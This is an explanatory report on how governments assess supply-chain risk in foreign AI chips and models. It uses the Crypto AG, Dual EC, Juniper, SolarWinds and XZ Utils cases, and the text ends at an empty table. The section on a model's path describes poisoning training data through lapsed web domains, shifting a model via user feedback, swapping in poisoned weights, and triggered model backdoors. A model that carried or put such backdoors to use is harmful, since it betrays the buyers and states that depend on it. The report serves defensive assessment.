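# How states decide whether to trust foreign-controlled AI hardware and models

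## What a state has to trust when it buys foreign AI chips or models

AI chips are processors that do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer produces by training on data. Only a few countries make leading-edge chips or models, so most governments that want advanced AI have to get it from abroad. They then depend on a product they did not design and cannot fully examine. The supplier, or a state with power over the supplier, might have hidden something in the product that copies data out or lets an outsider switch it off.

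The same doubt would arise in any international agreement on AI, because a government that distrusts a chip has little reason to trust a compliance check that runs on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Its methods for tracking AI chips, whether through visiting inspectors or features inside the chips, depend on a secure chip supply chain, and the potential cheaters it considers are well-resourced states.

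### Backdoors and honest mistakes

A backdoor is a function that someone hides in a product to gain access or control that the owner did not agree to. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. A remote shut-off, or kill switch, lets someone other than the owner disable a device from a distance. It is a backdoor only if the supplier hid it from the owner.

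The buyer wants assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a product does what it should and nothing else. *System Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as confidence that a system works as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities, intentional or unintentional. Engineers can treat both kinds of vulnerability alike because they have to fix both. A government choosing suppliers would like to tell them apart, because a mistake can be patched, while a planted flaw is a reason to change suppliers.

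A state that finds a flaw in a foreign chip or model often can't tell whether it was put there on purpose. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), break every backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger that checks the input, a payload that the trigger sets off, and a privileged state that the payload leads to. Sometimes the path from trigger to payload is explicit in the code, as with a secret password that the makers wrote into the program, and nobody writes that by accident. In other cases the path runs through what looks like an ordinary bug. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor if there are non-technical grounds to argue intent, and an accidental vulnerability if there is no evidence of intent. They concede that the two are indistinguishable on purely technical grounds. None of the eleven real-world backdoors in their main comparison was deniable, but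 this is weak reassurance, because a deniable backdoor that somebody finds may well be recorded as a bug.

*The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, describes two lines that Larry McVoy noticed in November 2003 had been added to a secondary copy of the source code of the Linux operating system. An expert reading them casually would take them for error checking. They seemed to reject an invalid request if it came from user number zero, the administrator, who may do anything. But the condition had one equals sign where a comparison needs two. In the programming language C, a single equals sign assigns a value, so the code set the user number to zero and gave administrator powers to any program that sent the invalid request.

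Programmers often make that mistake by accident. This change raised suspicion because it had no record of approval, did not appear in the master copy, and had apparently been inserted by someone who broke into the server. Nobody has established who did it. A government that buys a finished product usually gets the equivalent of the two lines without the approval records, so it has to ask who had the chance to change what.

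### The path of a chip

A state that buys a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA has to trust the people who design it. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA counted about 42,000 employees in 38 countries, including 31,000 in research and development. A malicious insider could alter the chip's design before anyone outside the company sees it. Chip companies also rarely design everything themselves. *SALTY* (2025), a paper on finding hardware Trojans, describes how they usually license ready-made design blocks from vendors around the world and build them into their own designs. Each vendor could hide something malicious in its blocks, and so could any state able to pressure the vendor.

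NVIDIA designs its chips but relies on foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, to manufacture them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains how this division of labour creates another security gap. The designer sends the foundry a file that specifies the shapes of the transistors and the wiring between them. The foundry uses this file to make masks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon. An outsider who intercepts the file, or a single foundry employee with access to it, could replace one small standard circuit with another. The employee could do this without anyone else at the foundry knowing. No update can remove the change after the chip is made.

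A hardware Trojan in an AI chip could corrupt a model, put a backdoor into it or leak information, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) adds a motive for attacking these chips, which is that they hold valuable model parameters while they run. It also warns that flaws introduced before fabrication can go unnoticed until the chip is in use.

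More companies handle the chip after that. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and uses contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron for assembly, testing and packaging. *SenTrojan* (2026), a paper on sensors, says a dishonest assembler or maintenance worker could swap components, add small circuits or change a board's wiring at this stage. An AI server has far more boards and components than a sensor, so the same attacks should be possible there.

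A state that buys foreign AI chips also has to trust their firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries. The agencies warn that AI chips give attackers extra openings through firmware and drivers, and they advise buyers to accept only signed versions. A digital signature shows that the code came from whoever holds the signing key, so it stops outsiders from slipping in false firmware but doesn't protect against a supplier who signs a bad version, willingly or under orders.

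Shipping can involve a government directly. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began considering sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's H200 case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a third-party laboratory headquartered in the United States to test the chips there before they are shipped. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch to confirm specifications such as processing performance and memory bandwidth. NVIDIA reported that it received a licence for small amounts in February 2026, had not yet earned anything from it, and did not know whether China would let the chips in. For a buyer in Beijing, the rule adds a stop at a laboratory under American jurisdiction where someone could tamper with the chips, though the requirement is not itself evidence of tampering.

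The designer can tamper with a chip for longer than any other party because firmware updates continue for as long as the chip is in service. A foundry or an assembler has one opportunity to tamper with each chip, while the designer, or a government that can give the designer orders, has a new one with every update the buyer installs.

### The path of a model

Far more people can interfere with a model's training data than with a chip, because developers collect much of their training text and images from the open web. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes one way to do this. Some training collections depend on content at particular web domains. When the registration of such a domain lapses, someone with no access to the developer or the model can take it over and serve altered content, which then becomes part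 of the training data for the next model trained on the collection.

After this first round of training, developers adjust a model's behaviour with smaller and more selective data. Insiders have the best access at this stage, but *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that some of the data is public, and that outsiders might gradually shift a model by manipulating the user feedback it learns from. Someone could also train a poisoned version separately and replace the real weights with it. *AI Integrity* recommends signatures and checksums at every stage of development to guard against such a swap. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

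Checksums are of limited use to a government that distrusts the developer, because they show only that the file matches what the source published. They do not reveal changes made before publication, as the joint guidance notes about data. The agencies describe a model with a backdoor as one that behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger. The file that carries a model can also contain ordinary malicious code, which runs when the user loads it. File formats that hold only weights largely remove that danger but do not make the model's behaviour any safer. Supporting software can also be compromised. In 2024, users of one published AI library unknowingly installed a program that mined cryptocurrency.

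Who can change a model after the buyer adopts it depends on where it runs. The buyer downloads an open-weight model's parameters and runs them on its own computers, so the copy stays the same unless the buyer changes it. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the buyer reaches it over a network. The provider receives every request and can replace the model overnight. It can also stop answering requests, so every hosted model has a remote shut-off, which is not hidden from the customer.

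### Three separate questions

A government that has traced all this still has to ask whether the product contains something hidden, whether the supplier's government could compel the supplier to add something later, and how bad the result would be, given the available substitutes.

Inspectors can investigate only the question about hidden contents, and their answer holds for the version they examined. The risk of future compulsion depends on law, ownership and whether the supplier keeps a channel into the product. The joint guidance tells buyers to look at ownership because control and influence over a supplier may change over time. Buyers may also be wrong about who owns the supplier, as customers of the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG were. Some governments have written legal tests for suppliers that are based on exposure to compulsion and require no finding about the product.

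The risk from what a model already contains is separate from the risk that its maker's government will later interfere with it. An open-weight model on a disconnected computer is nearly immune to later orders from that government, but it still contains everything that went into it during training. A hosted model from an honest company may contain nothing hidden and still be fully exposed to a later order.

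The potential harm from a foreign chip or model depends on how it is used. A foreign model that summarises press articles for a ministry can mislead it, but one that writes software for the power grid could do far more serious damage. The availability of substitutes matters just as much. NVIDIA reports that the Chinese government has encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from using NVIDIA's data-centre products. A state with domestic suppliers can act on a modest suspicion, while one without them must accept the risk, do without, or turn to another foreign supplier that it has to vet in the same way.

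### How far a clean inspection should move belief

If inspectors examine a product and find no backdoor, it may still have one that they missed. Their clean result makes a backdoor less likely, and how much less depends on how good they are at finding one.

Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the inspection, and d the chance that the inspection finds a backdoor that is there. Take 1,000 products with p at 10%, so that 100 have a backdoor and 900 do not. If d is 60%, the inspectors catch 60 of the 100 and miss 40. The products that pass are the 900 clean ones and the 40 misses, so the chance that a passing product has a backdoor is 40 in 940, about 4.3%. If d is only 10%, they miss 90, and the chance is 90 in 990, about 9.1%. That inspection has hardly moved the starting figure. In general:

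probability of a backdoor after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The chance that a product has a backdoor despite passing inspection is the share of all products that have a backdoor and pass, divided by the share of all products that pass. If 10% of products have a backdoor, an inspection would have to catch about 91% of them to bring that chance down to 1%.

| Probability before inspection | After a clean result, d = 10% | d = 60% | d = 90% |
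|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | 9.1% |

If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplier is untrustworthy, and the supplier passes a very good inspection, its estimate should fall to 9.1%. A government that starts at 10% would reach the same estimate after the supplier passes a poor inspection. Two governments can therefore accept the same inspection report and reasonably disagree about whether to buy, because they started with different estimates.

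The formula assumes that inspectors never flag a clean product. If they wrongly flagged 20% of clean products, then with d at 60%, 720 of the 900 clean products would pass, along with the 40 compromised ones that inspectors missed. A product that passed would then have a 5.3% chance of being compromised, instead of 4.3%. An alarm would also no longer prove that a product was compromised.

The harder problem is knowing d. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the realistic high-resolution methods for chips grind or etch the chip away and photograph it with an electron microscope, which destroys it, so inspectors can open only a few. One may be enough if somebody altered the masks, since every chip made from them has the change. If somebody altered one chip in a hundred, a random sample of 20 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. Detection also depends on what the attacker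 is able to change. Dorschel and colleagues studied only attackers who swap standard circuits from the foundry's own library, because they see no practical defence against an unrestricted attacker. A detection rate from such a study applies to the kind of Trojan the researchers looked for, and a state that knows how its customer inspects will try to use another kind.

No one can measure p directly either, so a government has to estimate it from the documented cases of what suppliers and states have done before. Evidence about d comes from the laboratory studies, in which researchers test how often they can find hidden functions in chips and models.

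## Crypto AG and the hidden ownership of a trusted supplier

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is probably the best-documented case of a supplier that secretly worked for foreign states. Governments bought its machines to encrypt the messages of their diplomats, soldiers and spies. From 1970 the company belonged to the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND.

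*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, drew on two leaked documents, a 96-page history that CIA historians finished in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Neither agency would comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later obtained the CIA history and had no doubt about its authenticity, though it found mistakes in the details about Switzerland.

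### The purchase

Boris Hagelin, the company's Swedish founder, had made a fortune from a cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In 1951, by Miller's account, he made a handshake deal with his old friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker, to sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved. Other customers would get older, weaker machines. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, nobody put the deal in writing and American officials turned down Friedman's early drafts, but Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted. The cooperation went much further by 1967, when the company launched the H-460, an electronic machine with inner workings designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking service.

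The Americans could already weaken the machines before they owned the company, but Hagelin was nearly 80, and they worried that a new owner might end the arrangement. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought him out in equal shares for about $5.75 million. Lawyers in Liechtenstein hid the buyers behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper and are not registered to a named owner. According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin had used a similar structure since the early 1950s to avoid taxes, so the company's ownership was already obscure. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

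The BND came to fear exposure, and on 9 September 1993 it agreed to sell its half of Crypto AG to the CIA for $17 million. Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA kept the company until 2018, when it sold off what remained.

Miller counts more than 120 customer countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, while Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, in *Operation Rubicon*, count over sixty. The company always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else, so some of these customers got secure machines. Jacobs (2020), in *Maximator*, counts more than a hundred countries that bought compromised devices, but he includes devices from other manufacturers. The two owners often quarrelled about which governments counted as friendly. The Americans wanted to send rigged machines to almost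 anyone they could deceive, including NATO members such as Italy, Greece and Turkey.

### What a weakened machine did

In daily use, a weakened machine scrambled messages and the recipient's machine made them readable again, just as sound machines did. Both steps rely on the machine generating a long stream of characters that should be impossible to predict. A weakened machine's stream looked random but contained a pattern that analysts who knew the design could find with powerful computers. The machine did not send anything out or give away its keys, and the agencies still had to intercept each message. But they could sometimes read it within seconds, when it might otherwise have taken months.

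*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, calls such devices weak, meaning that a codebreaker could break their encryption with realistic effort. The two owners also planned for the flaws to be discovered, and according to the BND history, the flaws had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and "easily masked as implementation or human errors". This fits what Thomas and Francillon call a deniable backdoor. Proof of intent eventually came from the owners' files, and examining the machines probably could not have provided it.

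According to the histories, at times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign-government messages that the NSA decoded. By the same accounts, American analysts intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on these machines during Iran's war with Iraq, and could read 80 to 90% of Iran's communications.

These numbers come from the agencies that ran the operation and were proud of it. Jacobs, a Dutch professor of computer security who spoke to Dutch intelligence sources, found that the histories sometimes credit the company's machines with too much. For example, the BND's papers link the machines to the Iranian messages about the murder of the former prime minister Shapour Bakhtiar in 1991, but a Dutch source closely involved said the Iranians had used a manual cipher. The 40% is therefore best treated as the owners' estimate.

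Other states could read the messages too. Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France belong to Maximator, an alliance that began in 1976 to intercept and decode foreign communications. Jacobs was the first to make it public. The BND gave its partners the algorithms inside the weakened machines, but each had to work out for itself how to break the encryption. A BND document indicates that the partners learned how the machines worked but not who owned the company.

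The knowledge spread further during the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina's navy and diplomats used Crypto AG machines, and Britain's codebreakers could not read their messages at first. A Dutch specialist travelled to Britain and explained how the machines worked. Belgium, not a Maximator member, also bought weakened machines, and both Maximator and the English-speaking Five Eyes alliance could read its messages. A buyer that worries about one foreign state may be exposed to half a dozen, most of which did not help plant the backdoor.

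### Why customers did not find out

The designers had built the flaws to pass the usual statistical tests, so a customer that ran those tests had almost no chance of finding the flaws. In the formula for a clean inspection, d was close to zero, so a clean result should not have made the customer less suspicious.

Swiss officials made a more serious attempt. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police consulted the army's signals office, which advised them in 1979 to get hold of a suspect machine abroad. The office did not obtain one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. Even with the insider's tip, its specialists concluded a year later that they could not prove the charge. They could not rule out manipulation either, because the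 machine's circuits did not match its user documentation. A clear finding would, in any case, have covered only the version sold to one customer.

The company's own engineers got further because they had the designs. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch tested the HC-570, and Spoerndli told Miller that they became convinced they could crack it by comparing only 100 characters of scrambled text with the original message. The chief executive eventually told a few members of the research staff that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government had imposed limits, and the explanation seems to have quieted them. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. He lost his job in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages.

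The owners expected suspicious customers to question the manufacturer, so they had recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. When Argentina concluded in 1982 that its equipment had exposed its communications, Widman flew to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an old speech scrambler but that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

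In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the company's owners, and held him for nine months. The BND secretly provided the $1 million that the company paid for his release. Bühler came home with his own suspicions and took them to the Swiss press. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed its purchases almost at once. Changing suppliers might not have helped Iran much. Jacobs writes that only a few companies sold such machines on the world market and that western intelligence services controlled most of those companies.

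Customers may also have trusted the products because other governments used them. Andreas Linde, who bought the company's international business in 2018, told Miller that he had dismissed the allegations as rumours, partly because so many governments were still customers and he assumed they had tested the products rigorously. If the governments made the same assumption about each other, the long list of customers was not evidence that the products were secure.

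The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it of ties to the West. Judging the supplier instead of the product protected them better than testing protected anyone else. But American analysts still learned a good deal about them by reading what other countries wrote about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing.

### What the Swiss authorities knew

The press reports about Bühler led the Swiss federal police to reopen the matter in March 1994. By November they had questioned him a second time, along with 20 current and former employees and board members. Only two people could describe alleged manipulation, and the others had just heard rumours. The police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German capital, but admitted in their final report, of 3 May 1995, that they could not establish who the true owners were.

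The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation reported in November 2020 that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service began collecting technical details so that it could break the machines' encryption too, but it told the police that it had no indications of foreign services behind the firm. It later secured access to the technical details with American consent. The delegation regards this as intelligence cooperation that makes the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what the company did.

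The service told none of the ministers in charge until August 2019. According to the CIA history, a board member told the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, about the ownership in the 1990s. Villiger told the delegation that he did not remember learning about it, and the delegation could not determine whether he had been told.

Every check the delegation learned of indicated that Crypto AG had never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities. The delegation thought it important that officials could examine the devices and even influence their design, which it believed was possible only when the supplier develops and builds them in Switzerland. It added that a state needs its own codebreakers for this work, because finding a weakness in a device takes the same skill as exploiting one. It concluded that, on security grounds, the federal government could not responsibly buy encryption from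 foreign suppliers.

### How far the lesson reaches

The delegation argues more convincingly for being able to inspect suppliers than for buying from domestic ones. Crypto AG was a domestic company with foreign owners. A second Swiss manufacturer sold insecure devices to the federal government, including the intelligence services, and to two large private companies. The defence department was able to close the security gaps once it knew about them. *Fall Crypto AG* does not name the manufacturer, but the broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

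The delegation also wants suppliers to be demonstrably Swiss-owned. This is hard to check, and the federal police once spent more than a year trying to learn who owned a Swiss company. A state without its own cipher industry cannot follow this advice.

The case is a warning to buyers who trust neutral suppliers, because Crypto AG served foreign intelligence for 48 years after the sale, and Swiss neutrality was part of its cover. The delegation observes that other states rarely expect a threat from Switzerland, which gives foreign services a reason to work through Swiss firms. It also found that Swiss law allows the Swiss intelligence service and a foreign service to jointly use a Swiss company to spy abroad. Proposals for neutral hosts of AI verification would require relying on a neutral state's oversight, and anyone who does so has to consider that the state's ministers may not know what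 their own intelligence service knows.

One case cannot show how common such arrangements are. The full story of Crypto AG came out because someone leaked two secret histories. Similar operations that never leaked are missing from the record, and so are the suppliers that had nothing to hide.

There are signs that other encryption companies were compromised too. According to a fact sheet the delegation received in 2007, many makers of encryption devices deliberately built in weaknesses for certain customers, and the intelligence services of the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice. Miller reports that the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and propped up a third. A government outside the inner circle of western allies buying a cipher machine in the 1980s would therefore have been right to start with a high p.

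That estimate does not apply directly to AI chips. Cipher machines carried the messages that foreign services most wanted to read, so control of a manufacturer yielded unusually valuable intelligence. Crypto AG was also small, with little more than 250 employees in the mid-1970s, and bearer shares concealed its owners. Secretly owning a company the size of NVIDIA would be much harder.

But a state can get a company's help without owning it. Hagelin cooperated for almost two decades before he sold his company. Jacobs describes how the Dutch electronics company Philips worked with Dutch codebreakers to weaken the commercial version of one of its cipher machines, and later made another weakened version for Turkey at American request. The Dual EC generator, a suspect method of producing random numbers, reached products through a published standard, so no one needed to buy a manufacturer to spread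 it.

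## Backdoors that entered through standards, software updates and shipping

Dual EC was a published method for generating random numbers, which encryption software needs for its secret keys. A computer has little true randomness, so it repeatedly applies fixed rules to turn a short random starting number into a long stream. At each step it keeps a secret internal number, called the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all of the generator's later output, including the keys. Part of the stream is public, because computers also send random numbers unencrypted when they open an encrypted connection. If the generator is sound, nobody can work out the state from those public numbers.

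The NSA designed Dual EC, and NIST included it in June 2006 as one of four generators in a standard for random numbers.

### Two public points and a secret number

Dual EC does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, using a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by s means adding s copies of it together. Computers do this quickly even when s has nearly 80 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from the starting point and the result.

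The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If the current state is s, the generator computes:

output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

Here x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. The real generator also drops a part of the output too small to matter. An eavesdropper who sees the output cannot recover s, so the next state stays hidden.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains how an eavesdropper who knows a number d for which P = dQ can predict all later output. The output reveals the point sQ. The eavesdropper multiplies it by d to get the next state, sP, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and can then compute all later output from that state.

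Some such d exists for any P and Q on the curve, but it gives a backdoor only to someone who knows it. A designer who picked d first and used it to calculate one point from the other would know it, while a designer who picked Q by an open procedure that others could repeat almost certainly would not. Both generators would work in exactly the same way, so no test of a finished product could show how the points had been chosen or whether Dual EC had a backdoor.

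### From the 2007 warning to the withdrawal

People writing the standard had doubts early on. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who holds such a private key can use the backdoor. Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating Q differently and did not allow him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered. By his account, the NSA explained that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

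In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told a cryptography conference that Dual EC might contain a backdoor. NIST kept it in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. The standard included instructions for users to generate their own points but recommended against doing so, and the government's certification rules for Dual EC allowed only the original points.

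Academic cryptographers considered Dual EC dead by the end of 2007. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and its output was measurably biased. Yet dozens of commercial encryption libraries offered it, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do this. RSA said it would not knowingly have installed a backdoor, according to *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About 'Back Doors' in Tech Products*, a 2020 Reuters story carried by Claims Journal.

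On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the New York Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. That month NIST (2013) advised everyone to stop using the algorithm and acknowledged that the standard had never described where the default points came from. NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from a revised draft on 21 April 2014. NIST announced the final version in June 2015, in *NIST revises key computer security publication on random number generation* (2015).

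Nobody has published d, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked memos and on how the points got into the standard. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA wanted to use Dual EC itself and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and ugly. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the NSA paying RSA to make Dual EC a default. Bernstein and colleagues noted in 2015 that the agency had not publicly explained the payment or its instruction to Johnson.

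Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers showed that the danger was practical. They put their own points, for which they knew d, into four encryption libraries. Using 16 processors, they broke a connection encrypted by one of RSA's libraries in less than three seconds.

### Juniper and the replaced point

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC in October 2008 to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Customers used these devices for virtual private networks, which are encrypted links across the internet. Juniper told a security researcher in 2016 that it added Dual EC to meet a "customer requirement", according to Claims Journal, but it has never named the customer. The researcher suspects a US government agency.

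In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that it used its own Q and fed Dual EC's output into another generator so that outsiders would never see the raw numbers. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, checked these assurances by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of ScreenOS. Juniper had offered no evidence that it chose its Q in a way that left nobody knowing d. The other generator never ran in the default configuration, because a programming error made ScreenOS skip it and send out raw Dual EC numbers. Several experienced researchers had read that part of the program and missed the error, even though they already suspected a bug there.

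The 2008 release also lengthened the random numbers that a device sends unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. At 20 bytes, even someone who knew d could not practically have recovered the state. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from the extra length. As far as they can tell, Juniper's own engineers made all the changes in that release, but it is impossible to tell why from the software alone. The changes might be what Thomas and Francillon call a deniable backdoor, or they might be bad engineering.

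For four years, only someone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could have exploited this, if anyone knew it. In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also changed the expected answer in a built-in self-test so that it would still pass. Juniper then sent the altered software to customers in its official releases.

Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, reproduces the company's advisory, which warned that customers had no way to detect whether anyone had exploited the flaw. The US government was already investigating by 18 December, according to Fortune's *‘Rogue Code’ Found in Juniper Networks Software* (2015). Juniper's initial repair only restored its old Q. The company promised to remove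 Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

Checkoway and colleagues argue that a weakness built for one party is an opportunity for others. The intruder in 2012 had to change little more than one constant, because everything else was already in place. Putting a backdoor into a sound product would have required extensive changes, which Juniper's staff might have noticed. Juniper told members of Congress in July 2020 that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators blamed China, though they would not describe the evidence. China's foreign ministry said it was irresponsible to make such accusations without conclusive evidence, and pointed out that the NSA had created the technology.

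US federal agencies used these devices, so an American design may have exposed American government traffic to a foreign state. Former intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA must now weigh the possible fallout before seeking a backdoor, and arrange some kind of warning in case an adversary takes it over. For a buyer, p therefore depends on the honesty of the supplier, the intentions of its government, and the chance that a third state gets in.

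Official validation did not protect customers either. An accredited laboratory had evaluated ScreenOS under the US government's rules for encryption products without noticing that the other generator never ran. Output tests could not have detected the intruder's change, because the numbers look equally random to anyone who does not know d.

### Tampering in transit

Someone may also tamper with hardware between the manufacturer and the buyer. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA newsletter from June 2010 that explained how the agency did this. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) describes how NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers, installed beacons (implants that later contact whoever planted them), resealed the packages and sent them on. One photograph showed staff working on a router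 from the American company Cisco. The NSA called such work "interdiction", according to Maass in *Core Secrets*.

*Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a fuller version of the NSA document, which describes equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. A beacon in the equipment called back after several months, and analysts then discovered that it also gave them unexpected access to the country's mobile phone network.

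Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on 15 May 2014 that customers trusted the company to deliver sound products to their doorsteps. *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014) reports his warning that the surveillance allegations could hurt sales of all American network technology. By March 2015 Cisco was offering to ship equipment to decoy addresses. Examining the design, or a sample at the factory, cannot detect tampering that happens during shipping.

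### SolarWinds, XZ Utils and the pagers

Attackers used software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, to deliver a backdoor to its customers. The updates were for Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. The attackers got into the system that turned Orion's source code into finished software and added the backdoor there, so reviewers reading the stored source code would not have seen it. SolarWinds then signed the updates and began releasing them in March 2020, and a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

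Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised software. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied it. The security company FireEye, itself a customer, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. One early clue was an unfamiliar phone that someone had registered to an employee's account.

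XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan, whose identity has not been established, contributed useful work to it for more than two years and gradually took over much of the maintenance from the volunteer who had been running it alone. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the main stable versions of Linux had adopted the release.

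On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed more than 30 people, including children, and wounded about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation.

The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. The New York Times reported that the Budapest firm was an Israeli front, so the deception began with the seller, as it did at Crypto AG. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had been suspicious enough to run the pagers through airport security scanners but found nothing. The Washington Post reported that Israel had been supplying Hezbollah with rigged walkie-talkies since 2015 and had used them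 to eavesdrop on the group for nine years.

### The Supermicro allegation

Some accusations of this kind are never publicly proven. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had hidden tiny chips on motherboards made in China for the American server company Supermicro. According to the summary in The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, the alleged victims were more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon.

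Krebs (2018), a security journalist, wrote the day after Bloomberg published the story that nobody had yet corroborated it. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, writes that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also rejected it. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

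Schneier found the attack plausible but did not believe the story. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of motherboards, a photograph of one would have appeared, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to get into such equipment. The missing photograph seems the stronger argument, because attackers do not always choose the easiest method. An extra chip is a physical object, and with more than 30 companies affected, somebody should have been able to produce one. The denials alone would count for less, since companies have commercial reasons to deny such an attack and governments may have secrets to protect. China's accusations about NVIDIA's H20 chips leave outsiders in a similar position.

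### How the proven cases came to light

Times in the table are measured from when the backdoor, or the arrangement behind it, was in place. For the intercepted shipments, the starting point is the 2010 newsletter, so the true figure is probably higher. Dual EC belongs here because of the leaked memos, even though nobody has produced the secret number d.

| Case | Route | Who found it | How | Time to discovery |
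|---|---|---|---|---|
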